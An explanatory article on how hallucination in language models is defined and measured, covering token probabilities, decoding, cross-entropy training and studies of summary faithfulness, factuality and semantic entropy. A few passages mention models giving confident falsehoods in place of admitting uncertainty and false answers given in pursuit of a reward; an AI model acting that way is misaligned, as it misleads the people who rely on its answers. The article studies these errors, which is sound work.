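# What counts as a hallucination in language models, and how token-level training objectives try to penalise it

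## How a language model assigns probability to the next token

A large language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce answers by repeating this calculation, adding one piece at a time. The answers are nearly always readable, but some contain errors, such as a wrong date, a court case that never existed, or a claim in a summary that is missing from the original document. Researchers call such output hallucination. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026), a mathematical introduction to the subject, describes it as readable text whose content is factually incorrect or inconsistent. Those are different faults, and the difference has led to competing definitions. Under any of these definitions, training can reduce hallucination only by changing the probabilities the model uses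 to produce its output.

### Tokens and the vocabulary

A token is a piece of text that may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary.

Many developers build that list by byte-pair encoding, a method first used to compress files. It starts from single characters, finds the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new symbol, and repeats. Baptista and colleagues apply it to the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", and replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede". The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, while the vocabulary has grown from three to five. For English, the procedure starts from roughly a hundred characters and ends with tens of thousands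 of tokens or more. Most of the common words become single tokens, while rarer words remain split into several. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models, gives a vocabulary size of about 128,000.

### From logits to probabilities

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The model turns this prefix into a list of numbers, a vector, which combines information from all the earlier tokens. It then compares that vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, write the comparison as

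z_i = w_i · h + b_i

where h is the vector for the prefix, w_i is the learned vector for token i, and b_i is a learned constant. The result, z_i, is the token's logit: a raw score that can be positive, negative or zero. After training, w_i stays the same whatever the prefix, while h changes with it, so "Sydney" can score high after one prefix and low after another.

Logits do not add up to anything in particular. A function called the softmax converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

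p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V))

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Every probability comes out above zero, and together they sum to one. The table applies the formula to an invented model with only four tokens to choose from after the Australian prefix.

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1.386 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Sydney | 2.485 | 12 | 0.60 |
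| Melbourne | 1.099 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Perth | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 20 | 1.00 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all four logits would multiply every entry in the third column by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged. Because every entry is divided by the same total, a token's probability can fall when another logit rises, even if its own logit stays the same. The training methods below use this effect.

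Unlike the example, a real model would give some probability to every other token in its vocabulary ("a", "the", "located"), and its tokenizer might split "Canberra" in two. The example also understates how well current models do. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) prints the output of a Qwen model with about half a billion parameters, small by present standards, which correctly names Canberra in a single sentence. But a correct first token doesn't guarantee that the tokens after it will be correct. After further training by the paper's own method, the output still opens with Canberra but goes on to call it the country's largest city, put it on the northern coast and give it more than three million people. Canberra is inland in the south-east and has fewer than half a million people.

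### From one token to a whole response

Once the model has its probabilities, a decoding rule picks one token and appends it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the rule picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete response is therefore a product, with one factor per token:

P(response | prompt) = p(y1 | x) × p(y2 | x, y1) × p(y3 | x, y1, y2) × …

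Here x is the prompt, y1 is the first token of the response, and each factor depends on everything before it. If a full stop has probability 0.90 after either city, the response "Canberra." has probability 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18, and "Sydney." has 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For "Canberra.", the sum is −1.609 − 0.105 = −1.715 after rounding. A response of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.90, has a probability of about 0.12, so a response can have a low probability merely because it is long. The number of possible responses also grows quickly with length. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of twenty tokens, far too many to label individually as true or false.

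The simplest decoding rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, so in the example it produces "Sydney" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so over a hundred runs it would produce "Sydney" about sixty times and "Canberra" about twenty.

A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. The program divides every logit by the temperature T before applying the softmax. At T = 0.5, the probability of "Sydney" rises to 0.85 and that of "Canberra" drops to 0.09; at T = 2, they are 0.42 and 0.24. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that every token keeps a probability above zero at any temperature. Practitioners therefore often combine temperature with a cut-off. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With k = 2, "Sydney" has 0.75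 and "Canberra" 0.25. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, that set is "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne", which excludes only "Perth".

*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) repeats the common advice to use greedy decoding for factual questions, since random sampling carries a greater risk of incorrect output. This works when the most probable token is the right one. Here, sampling would give the right answer one time in five, and greedy decoding would never give it. Tuning the temperature or cut-offs would not help either, because these settings leave the order of the surviving tokens unchanged, with "Sydney" first. Sampling a hundred answers and keeping the most common would almost certainly return "Sydney" too. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration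 with Unlikelihood Training*, made a similar criticism of attempts to fix repetitive text with new decoding rules, which leave the model's poor probabilities in place. Putting "Canberra" ahead of "Sydney" requires changing the logits through training.

### The cross-entropy loss

Training needs a number that measures how badly the model has done, and developers call that number the loss. For most of training it comes straight from existing text. Suppose that a training document contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". At the position after "is", "Canberra" is the reference token: the token that the document has there and that the loss treats as correct. All the other tokens that the model could have produced, "Sydney" among them, are competing tokens. The cross-entropy loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reference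 token:

loss = −ln p(reference) = −ln 0.20 ≈ 1.61

The logarithm here and in later calculations is the natural logarithm. A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.60 would have a loss of 0.51, and at 0.99 the loss would be 0.01. The loss has no upper limit. It is 4.61 at a probability of 0.01, and each further halving of the probability adds another 0.69. The loss for a whole document is the sum of the losses at each position. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, a lower total loss means that the model gives the whole document a higher probability.

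An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens has a loss of ln V per token, or about 11.8 for a vocabulary of 128,000. Loss per token therefore depends on the tokenizer as well as the model, which makes models hard to compare. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that average loss per token favours small vocabularies even among models that have learned nothing, and that the usual remedy, dividing by bytes of text instead of tokens, has biases of its own. A lower loss is reliable evidence of better prediction only when the models share a tokenizer and are tested on the same text.

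Training lowers the loss through gradient steps. The gradient measures how strongly, and in which direction, a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect the loss. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. A step on the Australian sentence pushes the logit for "Canberra" up and the logits for its competitors down, with the strongest push on the competitors to which the model had given the most probability.

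The upward push alone would lower the other tokens' probabilities. If Canberra's logit rises by 1 and the other three stay the same, its entry in the table goes from 4 to 10.87, the total becomes 26.87, and the probabilities become 0.40 for Canberra, 0.45 for Sydney, 0.11 for Melbourne and 0.04 for Perth. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes this as implicit suppression. The training text never marks "Sydney" as wrong, but the probability of "Sydney" falls because the probabilities must sum to one. A real training step adjusts parameters used for every prompt, so a step that raises the probability of "Canberra" after this prefix may also raise it after "The capital of New Zealand is".

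*Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) notes that during pre-training, the model predicts each token from the preceding text in the training data. When the model generates text, the preceding text includes tokens it has already generated. If the decoding rule has picked "Sydney", the model must continue a sentence that is already false, and a fluent continuation may well elaborate on the mistake. Welleck and colleagues list this build-up of errors among the flaws of training on next-token prediction alone.

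### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the time. The model processes an enormous amount of text, and the training program lowers the cross-entropy loss position by position. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process in unusual detail for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which were pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, pre-training and two shorter follow-up stages took about 47 of the 56 days before final evaluation, on up to 1,024 graphics processors.

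Supervised fine-tuning usually follows pretraining. The loss is still cross-entropy, but the training text now consists of prompts paired with good answers, so the model learns to answer a question instead of continuing it.

Training on preferences replaces the single reference answer with a comparison. A person or another model marks which of two responses to the same prompt is better. In the standard pipeline, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, developers first train a reward model to predict these judgements. They then adjust the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward, usually with a penalty for drifting far from an earlier version of the model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the language model directly on the pairs and, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, needs no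 explicit reward model.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The scorer may be a reward model, as in the standard preference pipeline, or a program that checks a sum or runs code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, stresses that the method cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. At a probability of 0.20, "Canberra" would turn up in about one attempt in five, often enough for training to reinforce it, but at one in a million it would hardly ever appear for the scorer to reward.

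Developers combine these stages differently. One version of Olmo 3 goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For its V4 series, DeepSeek fine-tuned separate specialist models, applied reinforcement learning to each, and then trained a single model to match the specialists' probabilities on text it had generated itself. According to the guide *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference training when a program can check the answers.

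Each training stage moves probability between tokens, but the signal need not be related to truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that pre-training text has no true-or-false labels, only examples of fluent language. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is fluent because it is grammatical and names an Australian city, one that is also the capital of New South Wales. "Melbourne" would be plausible too, since the federal parliament sat there until 1927, but both answers are false today. By what standard is "Sydney" a hallucination, and which training signal would make it less likely?

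## Hallucination as unfaithfulness to a source

The older standard in research on generated text compares the output with material that the user supplied, such as a sentence to translate, an article to summarise, or the statistics of a basketball game to write up. Output is faithful if it agrees with this source and a hallucination if it departs from it, even if the output is true. For example, if the user supplies a travel brochure that wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Canberra" is a hallucination, whereas "Sydney" would be one if the source were an encyclopaedia entry that correctly named Canberra.

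### From translation to summarisation

In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) trace the word "hallucination" to computer vision, where researchers used it approvingly for programs that fill in missing detail in an image. In machine translation, it came to mean a fault. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018, usually cited as "Lee et al.") used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material", which they found easy to provoke in many common designs of translation system.

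*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) includes an example in which the German sentence is about something that only more rigorous controls would detect. The system's English translation begins "blood alone moves the wheel of history". Because the translation is fluent, a reader who knows no German would have little reason to suspect that it is unrelated to the original.

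To find such cases automatically, Agarwal's team altered the input slightly and checked whether the translation changed drastically. Raunak and colleagues used a simplified version of this test. They had the system translate a German sentence and kept the sentence only if the result somewhat resembled a human translation, scoring above 0.09 on a variant of BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. They then added one common word to the front of the German sentence and had the system translate it again. If the two translations had almost nothing in common (a score below 0.01), they counted the second as a hallucination. They tried 30 such words on the 100 training sentences that the system had memorised most strongly, and 51 of those sentences produced at least one hallucination, compared with one of 100 other sentences chosen at random. With the coarsest of their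 three measures of memorisation, the counts were eight and four.

This test compares two translations with each other, not with the meaning of the source, so a system that produced the same nonsense both times would pass. Raunak and colleagues therefore added a second category, natural hallucination, for a severely inadequate translation of an unaltered sentence. Natural hallucinations are hard to collect. According to *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), they are much rarer than hallucinations in summarisation, possibly because a translator has less freedom over what to include.

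Summarisation research also used a broader definition of hallucination than translation research, where the term meant an output entirely unrelated to its source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if the document doesn't support any part of it, even a single first name. Paraphrases and reasonable inferences from the document don't count as hallucinations.

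The survey by Ji and colleagues extended the idea to dialogue, question answering and the description of data tables. It defines hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", but relies almost entirely on the second criterion, treating faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination. Taken literally, the definition has some odd results. For example, if a model recites a real person's phone number from its training data, the survey counts the number as a hallucination, even though it is correct, because it wasn't in the source.

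### Contradicted content and unsupported content

An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. An extrinsic hallucination, in the source-based sense, is content that the source neither supports nor refutes. (Some later papers use "extrinsic" for content inconsistent with the training data, which is a different test.)

Ji and colleagues illustrate both with one short article. In the article, the American regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and scientists think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year, although clinical trials have started. The summary sentence "The first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021" is an intrinsic hallucination, because the article gives the year as 2019. "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine" is extrinsic, because the article doesn't mention China. This second sentence is still true, because Chinese trials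 began in March 2020.

Maynez and colleagues draw the line differently, sorting hallucinations by where their content came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material found in the document, and an extrinsic one brings in material from outside it. The two schemes often agree, but they can classify a wrong date differently. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, discuss a summary that says Ban Ki-moon was elected to a second term as UN Secretary-General in 2007, when the article says 2011. They call the error extrinsic because "2007" appears nowhere in the article. Ji and colleagues classify the wrong year for the Ebola vaccine, which is the same kind of error, as intrinsic.

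The schemes also differ in the other direction. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a journalist's summary that says "President Obama" when the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting them. They call this an intrinsic hallucination, although nothing in the article contradicts it. Separate rates for intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination are therefore hard to compare across papers, and the combined rate is safer to use.

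### The study of BBC summaries

Maynez and colleagues used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC news articles, each with a one-sentence summary. They picked 500 articles at random from the part of the collection reserved for testing and gathered five summaries of each, one by a journalist and four by machine:

- PtGen, a recurrent network that can copy words directly from the article
- TConvS2S, a convolutional network that also uses information about the article's topics
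- TranS2S, a Transformer (the design behind today's language models) with no pre-training
- BertS2S, a Transformer that starts from the pre-trained model BERT

A fifth system, based on an early GPT model, did so badly on automatic measures that they left it out of the human evaluation.

That made 2,500 article-summary pairs, each judged by three annotators who were fluent in English and had practised in two pilot rounds. They were told to ignore the summary's quality, mark each stretch that the article didn't support, and label it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated if it contained at least one word that all three had marked. In a second round, annotators searched Wikipedia and Google to decide whether the hallucinated machine summaries were nevertheless true. The table gives the results as percentages of each system's 500 summaries. The intrinsic and extrinsic columns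 overlap because one summary can contain both.

| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Hallucinated but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.6 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.4 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 7.8 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not checked |

Every system hallucinated in more than 70% of its single-sentence summaries. This count is conservative because of the unanimity rule. The second round included 1,869 of the 2,000 machine summaries (93%), apparently because a summary advanced if even one annotator had marked it. Pre-training helped, as the pre-trained BertS2S produced the largest number of faithful summaries and the largest number that were unfaithful but true.

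The paper's other main finding is that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Its figures give about 94% across the four systems together. The paper also says the figure is over 90% for BertS2S alone, which is slightly too high: 6.6 of that system's 64.1 percentage points were true, leaving just under 90% erroneous. "Erroneous" is also a harsh word for what the annotators measured, because a summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed that it was and they found evidence for everything in it. One GPT summary correctly gave 2016 as the year of a London mayoral election, a date missing from the article, but it was not counted as true because it also named a Conservative MP, Zac Goldwin, who doesn't exist.

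The last row of the table is the most awkward for the source-based definition, because BBC journalists "hallucinated" about as often as the systems did and added outside material more often than any of the four. XSum's summaries are the opening sentences of the articles, where journalists put facts that they don't repeat further down. Maynez and colleagues presumed these sentences to be true and didn't check them. The overall hallucination rate therefore can't be used to distinguish the journalists' summaries from those of a system that invents facts. The intrinsic rate is more useful for this, at 7.4% for the journalists and at least 16.9% for the systems. The same opening sentences are also the references in training, where the cross-entropy loss treats every added fact as correct.

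All four systems are older than ChatGPT, and their rates are no guide to how often a current model strays from a document.

### True and false additions

Judging whole summaries hides how many of the individual additions are right. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, looked at single entities instead: people, places, dates and numbers. (Their introduction gives the hallucination rate of BertS2S as 64.1%. That is the extrinsic rate alone, and the full figure is 73.1%.)

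They ran BART, a newer pre-trained model, on 800 XSum articles and extracted 2,838 entities from its summaries. Five people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, labelled the entities. They first checked whether the article supported each entity. If it didn't, they searched online, and they labelled the entity false if they could neither prove nor disprove it. The article supported 1,921 entities (68%). Another 441 (16%) were unsupported but true, and 421 (15%) were unsupported and either false or unverifiable. The remaining 55 (2%) were intrinsic errors, such as a number from the article attached to the wrong event.

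True additions thus slightly outnumbered false ones. According to the paper's conclusion, more than half of the hallucinated entities were factual, but the share falls to 48% when intrinsic errors are counted.

This result is compatible with the earlier study, even though only about 6% of extrinsic hallucinations passed there. BART may have learned more facts. The results also depend on whether whole summaries or single entities are judged. If a summary contains two additions, each with an independent even chance of being true, both will be true only a quarter of the time. Checking only entities also misses errors in the rest of the sentence, such as a claim that someone won an election when he had only won the nomination.

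Cao and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns can help identify which additions are true. For each entity in a summary, one model estimated its probability from the rest of the summary alone, and another estimated it from the rest of the summary and the article. With the article, the average probability was 0.76 for supported entities, 0.60 for true additions and 0.13 for false ones. They fed both probabilities into a simple classifier, along with whether the entity appeared in the article. The classifier was 91% accurate at telling true entities from false ones, compared with 81% for a rule based only on whether the entity appears in the article. It was hardly better than that rule at deciding whether an entity was supported (93.1% against 92.9%). When it had to distinguish supported entities, true additions and false additions, it identified only 56% of the false additions.

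The classifier was then used to set rewards for training. Entities in the reference summaries that it classified as false earned a negative reward, and everything else earned a positive one. With a moderate penalty, the share of true entities in the new summaries rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, and the share of true additions rose from 21.4% to 24.0%. The model had apparently learned to drop false additions without dropping the true ones. However, the same classifier provided both the rewards and these scores, which weakens the evidence. Two separate automatic measures of faithfulness rose by much less, from 25.9 to 26.5 and from 34.6 to 37.3.

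### Four combinations of faithfulness and truth

Faithfulness and truth can come apart in either direction. Three of the examples below come from Cao and colleagues, and the brochure is invented.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | An article describes a panda at Edinburgh Zoo, and the summary names the zoo. | A brochure names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the summary repeats it. |
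| **Unfaithful** | An article says that a dog walker found a chameleon in Marl Park, and the summary adds that the park is in Cardiff. | An article marks the anniversary of a siege in Sydney, and the summary places the siege at the "Waverley cafe". It took place at the Lindt café. |

A training signal that penalises unfaithfulness makes everything in the bottom row less likely, and one that penalises falsehood does the same for the right-hand column. Both penalise the Waverley café, but only the first penalises Cardiff. For the brochure, the first favours "Sydney" and the second favours "Canberra". Careful wording can avoid that conflict, since "the brochure gives Sydney as the capital" is both faithful and true. Wording can't resolve the Cardiff case, because the summary either includes the city or leaves it out.

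### Whether to penalise true additions

One argument for penalising extrinsic hallucinations is that a reader who has only the article can't tell the true ones from the false ones. "Cardiff" and "Waverley" are both plausible names that the article doesn't contain. In Cao and colleagues' sample, about half of these additions were true. Their annotators needed a search engine to check them, whereas an annotator can judge faithfulness from the document alone. Ji and colleagues report that most of the literature treats extrinsic hallucinations with caution for this reason, even though some are correct and helpful. A detail that is true of most patients may be false of a particular one, and Ji and colleagues also point out that a hallucination in a summary of patient records could endanger someone.

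Maynez and colleagues, by contrast, accept additions that improve a summary, provided that these are factual given the document and the relevant background knowledge. They note that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. Cao and colleagues give the example of an article that refers only to "Mr Juncker". BART's summary used his full name and title, European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which was correct and saved the reader from looking him up. The journalists' own sentences are weak evidence for this view, because the journalists wrote them to introduce an article that readers were about to see.

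Chen and colleagues found that a crude method of enforcing faithfulness reduced extrinsic hallucinations but increased intrinsic ones. Their program looked for names and numbers in BART's summaries that didn't appear in the article, and swapped in others of the same type that did. A second model, trained to recognise faithful summaries, then chose between the original and altered versions. Human annotators judged 95 of the changed summaries. The faithful share rose from 23.8% to 59.5% and extrinsic hallucinations fell from 71.7% to 9.2%, but intrinsic hallucinations rose from 1.7% to 29.1%. The sample is small, with margins of error of around 12 points on several of these figures, but the rise in intrinsic hallucinations is too large to be explained by chance.

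In one case, BART had written that Helmut Kohl, the former German chancellor, died at the age of 87. This was true, but the article didn't give his age, so the program replaced 87 with 39, a number from elsewhere in the text. Deleting the age would have left a sentence that was both faithful and true. In another case, the program changed "three fugitives" to "two" because the article never used the word "three", although it implied that number and the original summary was therefore faithful. These cases show that the value of penalising unsupported content depends on what replaces it, not that models should be free to add facts.

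The stricter rule is the better default when people will rely on a summary as a record of the document, as with a summary of a patient's notes or a contract. In a news digest, it deprives readers of useful context. It is also less necessary when a system can look up and cite what it adds.

Many questions people ask chatbots come without a document, so the answer has no source to be faithful to. Ji and colleagues found that research on question answering mostly dealt with this by treating world knowledge as the source. Under that definition, faithfulness is the same as factual accuracy, so the answer "Sydney" is wrong regardless of what the brochure says.

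## Hallucination as error about the world, the training data or the model's own knowledge

When a question comes without a source document, researchers have to check the answer against something else. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) use real-world facts. They argue that earlier systems each performed one task, whereas chat models take open-ended requests and their hallucinations are mostly factual errors. Other researchers compare the answer with the model's training data, or with the answers the same model gives when asked again, and an answer can pass one of these three tests but fail another.

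### Errors about the world

Huang and colleagues keep faithfulness as one branch of hallucination and add a second, factuality hallucination, for output that conflicts with real-world facts or that nobody can verify against them. They also widen the faithfulness branch to include ignored instructions and self-contradiction. The examples in the table are theirs.

| Branch | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
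| Factuality | Contradiction: wrong entity | Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone. (Alexander Graham Bell did.) |
| Factuality | Contradiction: wrong relation | Edison invented the light bulb. (He improved on earlier designs.) |
| Factuality | Fabrication: unverifiable | Building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger". |
| Factuality | Fabrication: overclaim | The tower is widely recognised as the start of the global green architecture movement. |
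| Faithfulness | Instruction | The user wants "What is the capital of France?" put into Spanish, and the model answers "Paris". |
| Faithfulness | Context | A passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region, and the summary places it in mountain ranges. |
| Faithfulness | Logic | The model reduces 2x + 3 = 11 to 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3. |

The case for the factuality branch is that people act on a model's answers, and a false answer misleads them in the same way whether the model learned it from a bad web page or made it up. Huang and colleagues therefore count a falsehood as a hallucination even when the model has copied it faithfully from its training data, as it might if many pages credited Edison with the light bulb. They also count outdated answers. By this standard, "Sydney" is a wrong-entity error however the model produced it.

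OpenAI's paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate" defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods that a model produces instead of admitting uncertainty. In one example, DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told to answer only if it knew the date. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. "I don't know" would have been an acceptable reply, and a reader can't tell from a date alone whether it is right. The paper also counts answers that contradict the prompt, an older category, as hallucinations. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the prompt and has only one.

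The clause about uncertainty describes how these errors typically arise and is not part of the paper's formal test. That test counts any plausible response containing a falsehood as an error, however sure the model was. A biography with one wrong date is therefore as much an error as one that is wrong throughout, though the paper concedes that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for long answers.

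Both definitions need someone outside the model to judge what is true. That is easy for the Canberra example and harder for some of the examples in the survey. Whether Edison "invented" the light bulb depends on how much originality the judge expects of an inventor. The table lists the Parisian tiger as an unverifiable claim, but a zoologist would probably call it false. OpenAI raises a different difficulty, in which a user asks about phones, means landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. A judge who has only the prompt and the response can't see the mistake.

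### Consistency with the training data

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, regard factual error as a separate problem from hallucination. They define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with what the model had access to, meaning its input or its training data. Their examples concern the question of when the latest Summer Olympics took place, as of December 2024:

- A model with training data up to September 2023 answers that Tokyo hosted the latest Games in 2021. This is false, because Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but it agrees with the training data. Bang and colleagues call it a failure of factuality and not a hallucination.
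- A model answers that the latest Games took place in Cape Town, which has never hosted them. This is an extrinsic hallucination in the training-data sense.
- A user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers "Paris". This is true, and it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the input.

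In another example, a user asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookshop in Hong Kong, and the model describes its unique collection of novels. Bang and colleagues class this as extrinsic too.

This paper, whose authors include Ziwei Ji, first author of the earlier survey of hallucination, keeps the survey's terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defines "extrinsic" relative to the training data. Under that definition, the summary sentence about China's vaccine trials isn't extrinsic if the model had learned about the trials from its training text. It may be intrinsic instead, since Bang and colleagues extend that category to content the input doesn't support.

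They argue for the split partly because judging facts requires an authority outside the model, whose rulings people may dispute, whereas the training data and the input are fixed. They also argue that the errors need different remedies. The Tokyo answer is the best one available from text that ends in 2023, and more training on that text wouldn't change it. The model needs newer information, for example from a search engine. For Storyhouse there is no information to supply, so the remedy is for the model to decline to answer. A developer who has only one overall error rate can't tell which remedy a model needs.

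This definition is hard to apply. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check an answer against it. Even for open models such as Olmo 3, checking a claim would mean searching trillions of tokens for anything that supports it, including passages that only imply it.

Training data also contain falsehoods. Bang and colleagues don't count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Text from the web almost certainly includes the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so their rule, taken literally, would not count that claim as a hallucination, no matter how many other pages name Canberra.

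Their benchmark is stricter than that. It takes questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that developers train on it, and adds questions about invented things that no training text could cover. A grader working from the Wikipedia article on Australia would mark "Sydney" wrong. In practice, the benchmark measures factual accuracy on subjects the model has probably read about and its willingness to decline questions about things that don't exist. This is useful, but it still relies on Wikipedia as an outside authority.

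The word "consistent" is also ambiguous. Storyhouse is absent from the training data, but nothing there contradicts its existence, so the example works only if "inconsistent" means "unsupported". Under that reading, a correct sum that nobody has ever written down might also be a hallucination, unless support includes whatever follows from the training text. And if someone had opened a Storyhouse after the training data ended, a description of it that happened to be true would still be a hallucination.

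OpenAI notes that many researchers use this rival definition, under which a hallucination is output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. OpenAI argues that its statistical result covers both definitions, because it assumes that all the training data are correct, and a false statement can't be grounded in correct text. Even under that assumption, an ungrounded statement may be true, like a birthday guessed correctly. If the training data include mistakes, a false statement can also be grounded in them.

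Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) adopt this split in *The Map of Misbelief* and criticise the older division into factuality and faithfulness. In their example, the context gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998. They claim that the older division would automatically treat this answer as faithful because it is correct. That isn't true of Huang and colleagues' version, which has a "context" subtype that covers this case. The two schemes agree on the Google, Paris and Mars examples, and disagree on answers like Tokyo, which are false but match the training data.

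### Answers that vary from run to run

The three different birthdays suggest testing for hallucination by asking the same question again, which requires neither a list of facts nor a copy of the training data. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) focuses on confabulations, which it defines as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on something irrelevant, such as the random seed, the number that starts the sampling program's sequence of random choices. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, KRAS G12D, even though the instructions are identical.

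"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" excludes three kinds of error that look to a reader like the ones it studies: consistent errors learned from bad data, such as common misconceptions; false answers given in pursuit of a reward; and systematic failures of reasoning. The paper argues that these errors have different causes, and that using a single word for all of them hides this.

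To find confabulations, they sample several answers to a question, ten in most of their experiments, and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. They then calculate the entropy of the groups, which is low when nearly all the probability is in one group and high when it is spread out:

semantic entropy = −(p1 ln p1 + p2 ln p2 + …)

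where p1, p2 and so on are the probabilities of the groups. For the invented model that gives Sydney 0.60, Canberra 0.20, Melbourne 0.15 and Perth 0.05, each city is its own group, and the entropy is 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.28 + 0.15, or about 1.06. The maximum for four groups is 1.39. By this measure the model is very unsettled, and "Sydney" is a confabulation.

Now suppose a second model gives Sydney 0.97 and the other three cities 0.01 each. Its entropy is only 0.17. Its answer is just as wrong and appears far more often, but it no longer counts as a confabulation because it hardly varies. A third model that gives Canberra 0.97 and the others 0.01 each would also have an entropy of 0.17. Semantic entropy can't distinguish a consistently right answer from a consistently wrong one, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee factual accuracy.

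Semantic entropy nevertheless picks out many errors. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of models and question sets, scoring how well it separated wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy calculated from the exact wording. The test counted every wrong answer, including the consistent ones that the method isn't designed to catch. The researchers take the result as a sign that confabulations made up a large share of the errors. The models included LLaMA 2 and others of its generation, so the share may be different now.

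Experiments by Hajji and colleagues support the idea that the causes differ. They compared detection methods on six small open models, using separate questions for each type of hallucination. Methods based on repeated sampling, such as semantic entropy, worked well for extrinsic hallucinations in the training-data sense but generally failed for intrinsic ones. This is probably because a model that ignores a document in favour of a well-learned fact does so every time. It would answer "Paris" on every run, regardless of what the document said about Mars.

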